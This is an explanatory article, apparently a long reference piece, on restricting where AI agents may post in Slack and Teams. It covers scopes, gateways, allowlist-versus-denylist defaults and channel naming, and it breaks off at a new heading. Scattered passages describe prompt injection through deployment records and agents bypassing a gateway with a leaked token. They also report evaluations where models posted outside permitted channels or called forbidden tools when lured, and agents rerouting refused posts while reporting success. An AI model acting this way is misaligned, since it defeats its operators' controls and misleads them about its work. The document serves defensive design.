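# Channel allowlists and denylists for AI agents that post in workplace messaging tools

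## How an AI agent gets to post in a workplace channel

Channel allowlists and denylists are rules that limit where an AI agent may post in a workplace messaging tool such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, rather than only answering in text as an ordinary chatbot does. Messaging tools divide a company's conversation into channels, which are named streams of messages shared by a set of members. An allowlist names the only channels where the agent may post, while a denylist names the channels where it may not post and leaves the rest open.

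Companies write channel allowlists and denylists because a message in a channel goes to all of its members at once. A routine report that bothers nobody in a channel of six engineers interrupts hundreds of people in a company-wide channel. If the report mentions a customer's outage or an unreleased product, deleting it does little once people have read it.

A company might have 400 channels in its Slack workspace (its own closed area within Slack) and run an agent that writes a short summary whenever its engineers deploy new software. The agent should post these summaries in #deploys and may post other output in #agent-output. The company wants to keep it out of #announcements, #general (which every employee reads), and #exec (a private channel for executives). Keeping it out depends on more than the wording of a list, because a message passes through several programs on its way to a channel,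 and they check different things.

### From the model's decision to the message

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as AI models that call tools repeatedly, in a loop, on behalf of a person. In the example the loop starts when a deployment finishes. The model reads its instructions, the record of the deployment and a description of each tool on offer. Then it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to a program. Stripped to its essentials, the request to post a summary looks like this:

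```
{
  "channel": "C0123456789",
  "text": "Payments service 4.12 is live. No rollbacks."
}
```

The first field holds Slack's ID for #deploys. The model generated that ID as text, just as it generated the sentence below. A request to post in #exec has the same form.

The model does not connect to Slack directly. The software around it passes the tool call to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Slack describes this protocol as an open-source framework for connecting AI applications with other software. The server turns the call into a request that Slack can process. In Slack's programming interface, the basic request for sending a message is chat.postMessage, and Slack's *chat.postMessage method* lists only two required arguments, a channel and a token. The token is a secret string that identifies the app or person behind the request and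 carries their permissions.

If the request passes Slack's checks, the message appears in the channel. Slack returns a confirmation with the channel's ID and a timestamp that serves as the message's ID, as the sample exchange in Slack's *Sending and scheduling messages* shows. If the request fails, Slack returns an error code, which normally goes back to the model. The model can then stop, report the failure to someone, or try another way to send the message.

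Some companies add a gateway to this chain. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks each tool call against a policy before forwarding it.

### What Slack checks

Slack first checks the token's scopes, which are the permissions attached to it. Posting requires the scope chat:write, which determines whether an app may send messages at all. An administrator who approves this scope can't use it to limit the app to particular channels, such as #deploys, though the title of an older Slack page about it, *Post messages in approved channels & conversations*, might suggest otherwise.

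According to *Permission Scopes*, a developer guide from Slack's owner, Salesforce, bots may post only in channels where they are members. If the deployment agent's bot belongs only to #deploys and #agent-output, Slack will reject its messages to any of the other 398 channels. The bot's memberships therefore serve as an allowlist of two channels, and the company doesn't have to write a separate one.

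Channel membership is a fragile allowlist, though. A second scope, chat:write.public, lifts the membership rule for public channels, which any employee can find and join. Slack's *chat:write.public scope* describes it as permission to send messages to channels that the app has not joined, and an app must also hold chat:write. Suppose that 320 of the 400 channels are public, including #deploys and #agent-output. With this scope, the agent can post in all 320 instead of only 2, including #general and #announcements. Only private channels such as #exec stay closed. Somebody has to reinstall the app before the new scope takes effect, but the person who approves it may not realize that it opens 318 more channels.

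An app without the chat:write.public scope can still post in a channel if it joins first. According to Practicalli's *Slack Scopes Overview*, either a user invites the app or the app calls Slack's join method itself. The method works only for public channels. Some MCP servers offer it to agents as a tool. MCPBundles, a vendor of such servers, tells agents in the tool's description to call it when a post fails because the bot is not in the channel. For an agent with this tool, the membership requirement hardly restricts posting in public channels.

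Using channel membership to control where an agent posts has a further drawback, because membership also controls what it can read. Slack sends a bot events from the channels it belongs to, so an agent that needs to follow the discussion in #general has to be a member there. If it also has the chat:write scope, it can post there too.

### Bot tokens and user tokens

All of this assumes a bot token, which represents the app under its own identity. Slack also issues user tokens, which represent a particular person. According to Slack's *Tokens*, a user token gives the same access to channels and conversations as the person has, and Slack performs write actions with it as if the person had taken them. Ussery (2026) writes in *Bot and user tokens explained*, a post on Slack's developer blog, that an app with the chat:write scope posts under its own name if it uses a bot token, and as the person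 who authorised it if it uses a user token.

Slack's official MCP server works with user tokens, so an agent posts as the person who connected it. Slack says the server's tool for sending messages can send to any type of conversation, including public channels, private channels, direct messages and group messages. Slack's API has an error code for attempts to post as a user in a channel the user is not in, so the agent can post only in channels that person has joined. For most employees, that is still a lot of channels. If an engineer has joined 85 channels, the agent can post in all 85, very likely including #general. If the head of engineering connects the agent, #exec may be one of them too. A misplaced summary appears under the person's name, so colleagues may think that person meant to write it.

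A bot token suits a deployment agent better, and Ussery recommends it for notifications, alerts and summaries in general. But Slack's official MCP server requires a user token, since Slack specifies user-token scopes for its tools. A company that wants the narrower access of a bot token has to run a different MCP server or call Slack's API directly.

Microsoft Teams similarly distinguishes between apps and people. According to an answer on Microsoft's support site, software can send live messages without relying on a user's identity only as a bot, and someone must first add the bot to the chat or channel. Otherwise, the app must act on behalf of a signed-in user. For chat messages, Microsoft's reference documentation lists a sending permission for apps acting on a user's behalf, but the only permission it lists for an app acting alone is for migrating old messages. Microsoft also has an MCP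 server for Teams in preview, with a single scope, McpServers.Teams.All, that covers chats, channels, the messages in them and some administrative tasks. Like chat:write, this scope doesn't specify a channel.

### Four places for a channel restriction

Since no scope includes a list of channels, the company has to put its list in the prompt, the tool server or a gateway, or approximate it with the platform's own controls. These options differ in how reliably they enforce the list and in who can change them. Companies tend to consider the second difference too late.

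The prompt is the set of written instructions that the model reads before it starts work. A rule such as "Post only in #deploys and #agent-output" takes a minute to write, and whoever configures the agent can change it just as fast, often without asking anyone. Text written by other people can also override the rule, because the model reads its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. If a deployment record contains the words "tell everyone in #general about this", the model may follow them as an instruction, even though the engineer who typed them was only writing a note to a colleague. When an outsider plants such text on purpose, security researchers call it prompt injection.

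If a company runs its own MCP server, the engineers who maintain it can make the posting tool reject every channel except the two allowed channels. If somebody else runs the server, the company depends on the owner's decisions. In May 2026, Slack added five tools to its official server, including one that creates channels and one that adds emoji reactions (Slack, 2026). The new tools need their own scopes, so customers keep some control over their use, but a restriction written for sending messages may not cover creating channels.

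A security or platform team usually controls the gateway. Its members did not build the agent and have no deadline that depends on it. One gateway can apply the same rule to many agents and many MCP servers. *Slack*, PolicyLayer's catalogue entry for one community-built Slack server, lists 204 tools and classifies 139 of them as able to modify or destroy data. PolicyLayer sells a gateway and so has an interest in large numbers, but a company would still not want to review a server of that size separately for every agent.

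A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. If the deployment agent can read the Slack token from a file and also has a tool for making web requests, it can bypass the gateway and reach Slack directly. This would violate complete mediation, an old computer security principle that requires every access to be checked. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that enforcement at the level of tool calls can leave such gaps. The gateway or the server behind it should therefore hold the token, and the agent should never have access to it.

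Slack's own controls do not have this problem, because every post to a Slack channel has to go through Slack. They are coarse, however, and many people can change them. Administrators approve or reject an MCP client as a whole. According to Salesforce's training material, people can invite a bot to a channel or remove it, so a colleague trying to help can give the agent access to another channel. A company can also restrict who may post in a particular channel. Slack explains how to make #general read-only for everyone without permission to post, and workspace owners can decide who may set such permissions if the organisation's settings allow it. These instructions are about people, but Slack's programming interface has an error code for posts to read-only channels, so Slack can refuse a program's post too. A company that relies on the setting to stop a particular bot ought to test it with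 that bot first. Microsoft's administrative control over MCP servers is even coarser. An administrator who blocks a server blocks it for every user and every agent, which would stop the deployment agent from posting in #deploys as well as everywhere else.

### Why a prompt is not enforcement

An instruction in the prompt influences which channel the model chooses, but it can't stop the message if the model chooses wrongly. Christodorescu and colleagues compare language models with older security mechanisms. A processor that blocks code in a protected region of memory from running does so every time, whereas a language model follows an instruction with some probability, which shifts with the input and the surrounding text. They point out that if a monitor correctly blocks 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Even without an attacker, an agent that posts 30 summaries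 a day and puts 99% of them in the right channel misplaces about two a week.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which a model was told to post its results only to Slack but published them elsewhere.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), a preprint from May 2026, measured how often agents choose forbidden tools over permitted ones, a problem closely related to channel restrictions. Uppala assembled 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each with a domain such as payments, analytics or messaging. An agent with the role "analytics" may use only analytics tools. Uppala then wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a forbidden tool, 50 in each of four styles: some name the forbidden operation openly, some only imply it, some claim special authority, and some lead up to it with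 a harmless first step. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and process an urgent refund.

Three models each attempted all 200 tasks under three conditions. In the first, the model saw both the permitted and the forbidden tools, with no guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools, but the prompt listed the permitted ones by name and prohibited all others. In the third, a proxy (a gateway in the sense used here) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it. The table shows the share of tasks on which the model called a forbidden tool, with 95% confidence intervals for the second condition.

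| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% (30.5–43.9) | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% (1.8–7.7) | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% (7.4–16.9) | 0% |

The prompt helped every model, and it helped Llama a great deal. But with the same prompt, 4% of the attempts went unblocked with one model and 37% with another. The rates without the prompt didn't predict this difference, since Qwen had the lowest rate without it and the highest with it. On tasks that only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen did slightly worse with the allowlist in its prompt (58%) than without it (52%). A company that changes its agent's model could therefore change how well the agent keeps to its channels, even if the instructions stay the same.

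These percentages should be read with caution. Uppala calls the prompt the strongest practical defence but tested only one wording, on three fairly small models, with tasks designed to make them fail. The set-up also required a tool call on every task, so models could not decline. Uppala ran a further test without this requirement, using 100 requests that the agent's permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the prompt to restrain it, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of them, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's 11.5% in the table is therefore probably higher than it would be if the model were free to refuse. However, in the same mode Haiku correctly completed fewer than a fifth of the requests it was entitled to carry out, so some of this restraint may be a general reluctance to call tools. None of these numbers is a good forecast for a particular company's agent.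 Still, it seems safe to conclude that no model reached zero with the prompt alone, and that nobody could have predicted how far above zero each would be.

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, as Uppala says. A model cannot pick a tool that is missing from its list, and if it invents the name of a hidden tool, the proxy checks again when the call is made and rejects it. The result would be 0% with any model and any 200 tasks, provided that every call goes through the proxy and no one has tampered with the agent's credentials or the register of tools. The proxy also adds little delay. On a single test machine, it needed about 1.5 milliseconds for a typical request, while a model takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond.

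Only part of this design works for channels. Uppala's proxy can hide the refund tool from an analytics agent because refunds have their own tool. Posts in #deploys and #exec use the same tool with a different value in the channel field, so hiding the tool would also stop the deployment summaries. Channel restrictions therefore depend entirely on the second check. The gateway lets the model see the posting tool, reads the channel field of every call and compares it with the company's list. The model may still try to post in #exec, but the gateway will not forward the call if the policy prohibits that channel.

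## Allowlists and denylists: what happens to a channel nobody listed

A gateway that reads the channel field of every call still needs a rule for deciding from the company's list whether to allow the post. Let C be the set of channels that the agent's token can reach, A the allowlist and D the denylist, with both lists drawn from C. An allowlist permits posts only in A, while a denylist permits posts in every channel in C except those in D, written C − D.

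In the widest case, the deployment agent's token reaches all 400 channels. An allowlist of #deploys and #agent-output then allows posts in only 2 channels, while a denylist of #general, #announcements and #exec allows them in 397. The same person could have written either list to keep deployment summaries in the right channels.

| Channels | Number | Allowlist alone | Denylist alone |
|---|---|---|---|
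| #deploys, #agent-output | 2 | permits | permits |
| #general, #announcements, #exec | 3 | refuses | refuses |
| Channels on neither list | 395 | refuses | permits |

The lists give the same result for the five channels that somebody considered and opposite results for all the others. An allowlist refuses any request that matches no entry (default deny), while a denylist permits it (default permit).

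An allowlist and a denylist permit exactly the same posts only when every reachable channel is on exactly one of the lists (A = C − D). The company could achieve this by putting 398 channels on its denylist, but the equivalence would end when someone created channel 401. The agent itself could create that channel if it has the channel-creation tool from Slack's official MCP server. If it created #payments-rollback, a denylist written that morning would let it post there, but an allowlist would not.

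The denylist's effect also depends on C, which other people control. If the agent uses a bot that belongs only to #deploys and #agent-output, C contains two channels, and the denylist permits both, as the allowlist does. If that bot gets the chat:write.public scope, C grows to the 320 public channels, which don't include the private #exec, and the same denylist permits 318. If the agent instead connects through the account of an engineer who has joined 85 channels, including #general and #announcements, the same denylist permits 83. The allowlist never permits more than two channels, whatever the size of C.

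### Both forms in real products

One community-built Slack MCP server offers both kinds of list in a single setting. Its documentation, *Slack MCP*, claims more than 9,000 engineers as users. The setting has the name SLACK_MCP_ADD_MESSAGE_TOOL, and posting is off by default. According to Glama's *Configuration and Usage*, a copy of the project's documentation in a directory of MCP servers, an administrator who enters channel IDs separated by commas restricts posting to those channels. An exclamation mark before an ID has the opposite meaning and permits every channel except that one. The value "true" permits all of them. With readable stand-ins for the real IDs, the deployment agent's two possible policies look like this:

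```
SLACK_MCP_ADD_MESSAGE_TOOL=C_DEPLOYS,C_AGENT_OUTPUT
SLACK_MCP_ADD_MESSAGE_TOOL=!C_GENERAL,!C_ANNOUNCEMENTS,!C_EXEC
```

In the server's source code, which Glama also reproduces, the program first checks whether the first entry begins with "!" to determine whether the list is an allowlist or a denylist. It then compares the channel in the tool call with each entry in turn. A match permits the post on an allowlist and refuses it on a denylist. If no entry matches, as with all 395 unlisted channels, one line of code permits the post when the list is a denylist and refuses it otherwise.

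Inkeep, which sells software for building AI agents, offers a different pair of options. Inkeep's *Slack MCP Tool* describes a "Selected channels" mode, which is an allowlist. An administrator picks from the channels where the bot is a member, and the tool rejects posts to any other channel. In "All channels" mode, the agent can post wherever the bot is a member. In the notation above, this is an empty denylist, which permits all of C. The documentation describes no way to exclude individual channels, so a company that wants its agent everywhere except #general has to keep the bot out of #general or select all the other channels one by one.

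Inkeep's product has a separate setting for direct messages, which is on by default. An administrator who selects two channels and changes nothing else therefore has default deny for channels and default permit for direct messages. That may suit an assistant that answers people individually, but an administrator who lists two channels for the deployment agent might not expect it to be able to message colleagues privately.

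### The argument for refusing by default

Security engineers have a long-standing preference between these defaults. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a survey that set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, tells designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Their argument can be laid out as follows:

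1. In a large system, designers will not think adequately about every object.
2. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse access.
3. Refusal is a safe situation, and people detect it quickly.
4. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes access tends to allow it.
5. People may not notice this in normal use.

Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that a system should refuse access unless someone has specifically permitted it. They add that a conservative designer should have to argue why an object should be accessible, not why it shouldn't be. But they were writing about people and programs sharing the information on one computer, and it isn't obvious that each premise applies to an agent that posts messages.

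Premise 1 also applies here. To write a good denylist, the agent's owner would have to consider all 400 channels, including private ones she has never heard of. If the agent acts with a senior colleague's user token, for example, it may be able to post in a private channel about a planned acquisition. The owner can't exclude that channel because she doesn't know it exists. To write an allowlist, she only needs to know where the summaries should go.

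Premises 2 and 4, which describe what mistakes tend to do, hold for omissions. If the owner leaves #deploys off the allowlist, the agent can't post its summaries there. If she leaves #exec off the denylist, the agent can post in #exec. Wrong additions have the opposite effect. An allowlist that includes #general by mistake lets the agent post there, and a denylist that includes #deploys blocks the summaries. So the argument must also assume that omissions are more common than wrong additions, or at least no rarer in the places that matter. This seems reasonable for a workspace in which people keep creating channels, because an omission can arise without anyone editing the list, whereas a wrong addition requires an edit.

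Premise 5 fits posting less well than reading. A person who reads a file without permission may leave no visible sign, but hundreds of people can see a message in #general. Somebody will probably complain within minutes, though by then, as PolicyLayer's *Slack MCP Channel Allowlists* points out, nobody can "un-notify" the readers.

In a quiet channel, Saltzer and Schroeder's worry applies in its original form. Suppose the agent posts a summary that mentions a customer's outage in a channel used by six contractors. The contractors may well assume they were meant to see it. If a denylist omits #exec, nothing reveals the omission while the agent has no reason to post there. As Saltzer and Schroeder say in arguing for simple designs, normal use doesn't usually include attempts to use improper access paths.

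### Who notices a refused post

Premise 3 is the least reliable one for agents. Saltzer and Schroeder could assume that a person who can't open a file she needs will complain to whoever runs the system. A refused agent receives an error message, and whether a human hears about it depends on the model, its instructions and how the company runs the agent.

The community server's error message includes the channel and the policy that the server applied. If the policy is an allowlist, the message includes the channel IDs that would have worked, and a model trying to complete its task may send the text to one of them. The deployment agent, for example, could send #agent-output a summary meant for a new #deploys-europe channel, then report that the task is complete. Nothing harmful would have reached the wrong audience, but the missing allowlist entry would be harder to notice.

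PolicyLayer lets rule writers set the refusal message, which could ask for a report, for example by telling the agent to inform the on-call engineer. This takes almost no effort and probably helps, but the agent may not follow the instruction, as with any other line in a prompt. The agent also needs a way to reach someone. If Slack is its only connection to people and the refused channel is the one they read, its report may sit in a transcript that nobody opens. Uppala's experiments counted forbidden tool calls, not what models told people after a refusal, so they don't show how often an agent would report one.

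Logs are a more dependable route. The community server's message-handling code produces a warning when it refuses a post, but only a "debug" entry, meant for troubleshooting, when it permits one. The default logging level, "info", leaves out debug entries, so this part of the program will by default log a post that the allowlist wrongly refused but not one that the denylist wrongly let through. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same asymmetry, but it helps only if somebody reads the log or sets up an alert for these warnings.

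PolicyLayer's log records each refusal with the tool and the rule responsible, but it leaves out the values in the call, including the channel. This keeps message text out of the log. However, an administrator can't tell from a logged refusal whether the agent tried to post in #exec or in a new channel where its summaries would be welcome. For that she would need another record, such as the agent's transcript.

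Without alerts, people discover a blocked channel only if they notice that a message is missing. The deployment agent posts 30 summaries a day in #deploys, so engineers who rely on them would probably notice within a day if they stopped. But the same agent might also have to warn the finance team when a deployment breaks invoicing, which happens about twice a year. If nobody put the finance team's channel on the allowlist, the omission could stay hidden for six months, until the incident that the warning was for. A test post in each intended channel on the day of installation would have revealed it.

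That case also casts doubt on the other half of premise 3, the claim that refusal is safe. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, traces the claim to Saltzer and Schroeder's unstated assumption that the system's goal is to use information. Under that assumption, if Alice asks for more information and the system refuses, she still has what she had before, so nothing bad has happened. Massacci notes that almost all their examples are about access to information, and that the only one about writing concerns people entering and changing their own data.

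He argues that this reasoning fails once software controls physical things. His starkest example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. By his account, the stall-control software prevented the pilots from taking control when they tried to override it. The software ended in a state that was valid under its own rules while the aircraft was out of control.

A deployment summary matters far less than control of an aircraft, but a post, like a command, can prompt someone to act, and refusing it can then do harm. For most summaries the harm is trivial, because an engineer can look up the deployment elsewhere. Refusing the invoicing alert may do more harm than posting it in the wrong channel. Premise 3 therefore holds for the deployment agent's ordinary work, provided that someone watches for refusals, but it fails for urgent messages. Adding one finance channel to the allowlist solves this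 problem, so the agent doesn't yet need a denylist. The objection is stronger when there are too many useful channels to list.

### An agent that has to answer everywhere

Suppose the company runs a second agent, which answers employees' questions about laptops, passwords and expenses. People ask these questions wherever they are working, so the agent is useful in nearly every channel. Its owner wants to keep it out of the same three channels, so her denylist has 3 entries. An allowlist with the same effect today would need 397.

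The short list is easier to write and to check. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "psychological acceptability", gives it some support. They warn that people make errors when they have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different specification language. The help agent's owner has "everywhere except these three" in mind. A reviewer can compare three entries with that intention in seconds, but few reviewers would spot a wrong ID among 397.

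However, the owner doesn't have to write the long list herself. In Inkeep's "All channels" mode, each team can decide whether to invite the bot. Membership then works as an allowlist that the teams maintain, and a channel that nobody has considered stays closed to the bot. The owner loses some central control, because someone may invite the bot to #general. A company that worries about this may want to combine membership with a short list of excluded channels.

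Another complaint about allowlists is their upkeep, but a denylist saves less work than it appears to. An allowlist needs an entry for each new channel before the help agent can answer there, while a denylist needs one only if the channel is sensitive. Somebody still has to look at every new channel to find out whether it is sensitive, and with a denylist, they can skip that check without anyone noticing. If the owner falls behind, an allowlist leaves a few employees without an answer from the agent, while a denylist lets the agent post in channels that nobody has reviewed. A denylist does save work when the company has good reason to think that new channels are almost never sensitive to this agent's messages.

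Blocked answers are a better argument, because they cause problems every day. The Universe of Discourse, a programming blog, describes a case outside messaging in which the designers preferred to err on the side of access. A website wanted to let cable subscribers watch premium programmes online, but the system that held the subscriber records was too slow to check every request, so the site kept copies of the records on a faster machine. The blog calls this a rare situation in which you want a login check to fail open, that is, to let people in when it goes wrong. Giving somebody a free television programme by mistake does less harm than locking out a paying customer.

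The comparison can be made explicit for a channel that the policy doesn't mention. Let p be the share of the agent's attempted posts in such channels that would be useful, b the cost of blocking a useful post, and h the harm done by a misplaced one. Default permit is the better choice if

p × b > (1 − p) × h

For the deployment agent, p is close to zero because it has no reason to post outside its two channels. Default deny is the better policy even if a misplaced summary does no more harm than a blocked one. For the help agent, p might be 98%. If a misplaced answer does 20 times as much harm as a blocked one, then for every 100 attempts default deny does 98 units of harm by blocking useful answers, while default permit does 2 × 20 = 40 by allowing misplaced ones. These figures are invented, but with similar ones the denylist is the better policy. The help agent also tends to have a low h,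 since it usually posts in reply to a question from someone in the channel.

A defender of denylists can also argue that h is low in almost every channel. Most misplaced answers are a minor nuisance, and serious harm is possible in only a few channels, so excluding those channels removes most of the risk and keeps nearly all of the benefit. This is the strongest argument for a denylist, and it would justify one for the help agent if its owner could be sure of having found all of those channels.

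The result depends heavily on that condition. Suppose the owner excludes #general, #announcements and #exec but overlooks one channel shared with a customer, where a misplaced answer would do as much harm as 20,000 blocked ones. If misplaced answers fall evenly across the 397 open channels, this omission raises the average harm from 20 units to about 70. Default permit then causes about 140 units of harm per 100 attempts, compared with 98 for default deny, which reverses the result. The even spread is a simplification, and an agent that answers only when asked may never post in the customer's channel unprompted. But the channels people remember to exclude are likely to be the well-known ones, and how well known a channel is is a poor guide to how much harm a message there can do.

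The owner can reduce this danger by shrinking C before she writes the denylist. A bot token with chat:write.public but no memberships in private channels keeps the help agent out of the acquisition channel, whether or not she has heard of it. She can see all the public channels, so she can then review them, especially for any that customers or contractors can read. Saltzer and Schroeder say that their principles are warnings, not absolute rules, and that a design that violates one deserves careful review to make sure the trouble is accounted for or unimportant. A help agent confined to public channels might pass such a review with a denylist. There is no similar case for giving the deployment agent a denylist, because its owner can name both of the channels it needs.

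## What a list entry refers to: names, IDs and kinds of write action

A list entry for #deploys could use the Slack channel's name, which people see and can change, or its ID, such as C0123456789, which Slack assigns. An agent can use either one to post in a public channel. According to Slack, the channel field of chat.postMessage takes an ID or a name, though Slack's instructions for private channels and group messages call for the ID.

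A gateway that compares text treats a channel's name and ID as unrelated values. If the denylist contains "#general" and the agent sends the ID of #general, no entry matches, so the gateway allows the post. If an allowlist contains "#deploys" and the agent sends the ID of #deploys, again no entry matches, but the gateway blocks the post. An allowlist therefore needs only the form that the agent sends, while a denylist needs every form that Slack or the MCP server would accept.

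The sample policy that PolicyLayer publishes denies #general, #announcements and #exec by name, although the company also points out that some community servers expect IDs. With one of those servers, the three deny entries would match nothing. (A rule that reads the wrong argument of the tool call has a similar effect.)

A gateway can avoid the problem by refusing any value that isn't an ID, or by converting names to IDs before it checks them. The order matters because the program behind the gateway may look up names itself. The command for sending messages in openskynet, a project derived from the agent software OpenClaw, looks up channel names in a stored directory and queries the messaging platform if a name isn't there. A gateway in front of such a program would compare the text "#deploys" with its list before the program had looked up which channel currently has that name.

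### Renamed channels, reused names and second workspaces

If the engineers rename #deploys to #releases, and the owner updates the agent's instructions but leaves the old name in its allowlist, the gateway refuses every summary. If the communications team renames #announcements to #company-news, a deny entry for "#announcements" no longer blocks posts to the channel, and there is no visible sign of this until the agent posts there.

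Reusing an old name is worse for the allowlist. A month after the engineers' change, the sales team might create a new #deploys to discuss product rollouts with customers. An agent that still sends "#deploys" as the channel name would then post its summaries where customers can read them. The gateway would permit this despite default deny, because the new channel's name matches an entry.

The table compares what happens when the agent and the list both use names with what happens when they both use IDs.

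| Event | Name on an allowlist | Name on a denylist | ID on either list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone renames a listed channel | Agent can't post under the new name | Agent can post under the new name | Nothing changes |
| A new channel takes the old name | Agent can post in the new channel | Agent can't post in the new channel, but can in the original | The new channel is unlisted |
| A second workspace has a channel with the same name | Agent can post in both, if its token reaches both | Agent can't post in either | The entry matches only the intended channel |

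The last row matters to large companies, which may use Slack's Enterprise Grid to connect several workspaces in one organisation. Each workspace can have its own #deploys. Slack prevents some mix-ups by returning an error if an app sends a channel name with a token that covers the whole organisation. But an MCP server may convert the name to an ID before it calls Slack, and then the result depends on which #deploys the server finds.

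People can't read IDs, so a reviewer won't know that C0123456789 is #deploys unless somebody has written the name next to it. A short script can compare the written names with the current ones and report any difference, so the owner learns that someone has renamed a channel. A channel's audience can also change while its ID stays the same, so an ID guarantees only that the channel is the same one.

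### OpenClaw's channel policy

OpenClaw connects an AI agent to accounts on Slack, Telegram, WhatsApp and other messaging platforms. According to OpenClaw's *Slack access control*, entries in its channel allowlist must be stable channel IDs. If an installation covers a whole Enterprise Grid organisation, each entry must also include the workspace, in the form `team:<team-id>:channel:<channel-id>`, so that a policy for one workspace can't apply to another. OpenClaw tries to convert names to IDs when it starts, and by default ignores any it can't convert. An administrator can allow direct matching by name with the setting `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`.

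A September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Slack access control* warns about an easy mistake. In "allowlist" mode, an entry such as "#eng-my-channel" never matches, so OpenClaw silently blocks all messages in that channel. In "open" mode, the same entry appears to work because OpenClaw doesn't need it to accept a message. An administrator could therefore test her configuration in open mode, switch to allowlist mode and find that the agent no longer answers. OpenClaw's own *Groups* documentation includes this mistake in a sample configuration that combines allowlist mode with the entry "#general".

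Loose identifiers can also weaken security. OSV's *GHSA c29c 2q9c pc86*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an OpenClaw flaw that could give one Slack identity the agent access intended for another. Administrators were told to use stable Slack user IDs in their allowlists until they could install the corrected version, 2026.5.3. The flaw concerned people rather than channels, but stable IDs are the remedy for both.

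An administrator might enter the correct IDs for #deploys and #agent-output but misunderstand what she has restricted. OpenClaw's channel allowlist controls where the agent listens. OpenClaw's *Groups* calls this "trigger authorization", meaning control over who can set the agent to work. OpenClaw drops a message if its channel isn't on the allowlist. Otherwise, it normally checks whether the message mentions the agent. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* likewise defines the list as the groups and channels that the bot accepts. The agent sends messages through a separate action of its message tool, and OpenClaw's documentation doesn't apply the allowlist to the destination.

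For an agent that only answers questions, there is little difference between restricting which messages it accepts and restricting where it posts. OpenClaw by default posts the agent's reply in the channel where the question came from, so an agent that ignores #general won't reply there. The list also controls whether OpenClaw posts a short introduction when someone invites it to a channel. But the deployment agent starts work when a deployment finishes, not when a Slack message arrives, so a list that filters incoming messages doesn't limit where it posts its summaries. An engineer in #deploys could also ask the agent to tell everyone in #general about an outage. OpenClaw would accept the request because #deploys is on the list, and the agent could then post in #general if its token allowed it.

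OpenClaw has controls on sending, but they are coarser than a channel list. An administrator can switch message actions on or off for Slack as a whole. OpenClaw's *Configuration* also describes rules that permit or deny particular tools and actions, but these have no field for the channel. Tests in the source code of OpenClaw (2026) show that an agent working in a Slack conversation can't send to Telegram unless an administrator permits it. A related setting, `allowWithinProvider`, can confine the agent to its current conversation within Slack, but only if an administrator sets it to false. That might suit the help agent, but it probably wouldn't help with the deployment agent, which has no current Slack conversation when it starts.

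Email has the same distinction between incoming and outgoing messages. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (April 2026) announced that its rules for agents' email accounts, which had applied only to incoming mail, could also block outgoing mail. To check whether a product's channel allowlist limits where the agent can post, a company should use a permitted channel to tell the agent to post in a harmless test channel that isn't on the list.

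The *Send Policy* in PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, would pass this test. It checks the destination before the message leaves, and it can act as an allowlist or a denylist. It also accepts the entry "origin", which stands for whatever conversation the agent's current request came from. With default deny, the help agent needs only this one entry, instead of the 397 it would have needed on an ordinary allowlist. This removes much of the denylist's advantage in convenience for that agent.

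PraisonAI compares the destination with the entries as exact text. As documented, a deny entry for "slack:#general" would not match the destination "origin", even when someone had asked the question in #general. To block those replies, the owner would also have to stop the agent from listening in #general. According to PraisonAI, an agent under prompt injection can't bypass the policy. That is plausible for an allowlist, but it is true for a denylist only if the software accepts no other name, ID or alias for each forbidden channel.

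### Patterns instead of exact entries

Exact matching prevents an entry from matching other channels by accident. With the exact comparison in PolicyLayer's gateway, an entry for "#general" doesn't match "#general-engineering". But an exact list needs a new entry for every new channel, so some products also accept patterns. PolicyLayer suggests using a pattern if a company names its bot channels by a convention such as bot-*, and Interven, another vendor, gives "#alerts*" as an example in its policy language.

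A pattern on an allowlist lets anyone who can name a channel add channels to the list. Suppose the list allows every channel whose name starts with "bot-". If a support manager creates #bot-complaints to discuss customers' problems with the company's chatbot, she also lets the deployment agent post there, probably without knowing the policy exists. Someone who renames a busy channel to #bot-news exposes all its members to the agent's posts at once. An agent that can create channels through Slack's official server could create a matching channel itself, and the gateway would let it post there.

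A pattern on a denylist blocks the agent from new channels that match it, whereas a pattern on an allowlist lets the agent post in them. An entry for "exec-*" covers #exec-hiring as soon as someone creates it, which a denylist of exact names would not. Employees can also extend the denylist by creating channels with matching names, but this only closes channels to the agent, and the worst result is usually a missing message. The pattern still misses a sensitive channel with an unexpected name, such as #leadership.

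Patterns also need names, because IDs don't indicate a channel's purpose. If the agent sends IDs, a "bot-" pattern matches nothing unless the gateway looks up each channel's current name, which brings back the dependence on names that IDs were supposed to remove. Patterns can also match unintended channels. In PolicyLayer's regular expressions, `bot-*` means "bot" followed by any number of hyphens, including none, so it can match #robotics unless the rule ties the pattern to the start of the name.

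An allow pattern makes the most sense when a company controls the prefix, for example because only the platform team's script can create channels that begin with "bot-". But that script could also add each new channel's ID to an exact allowlist when it creates the channel. If the company does not control the prefix, the pattern is better used to suggest entries. A daily job can list new channels that match the pattern, and a person can approve their IDs.

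### Write actions that a message rule misses

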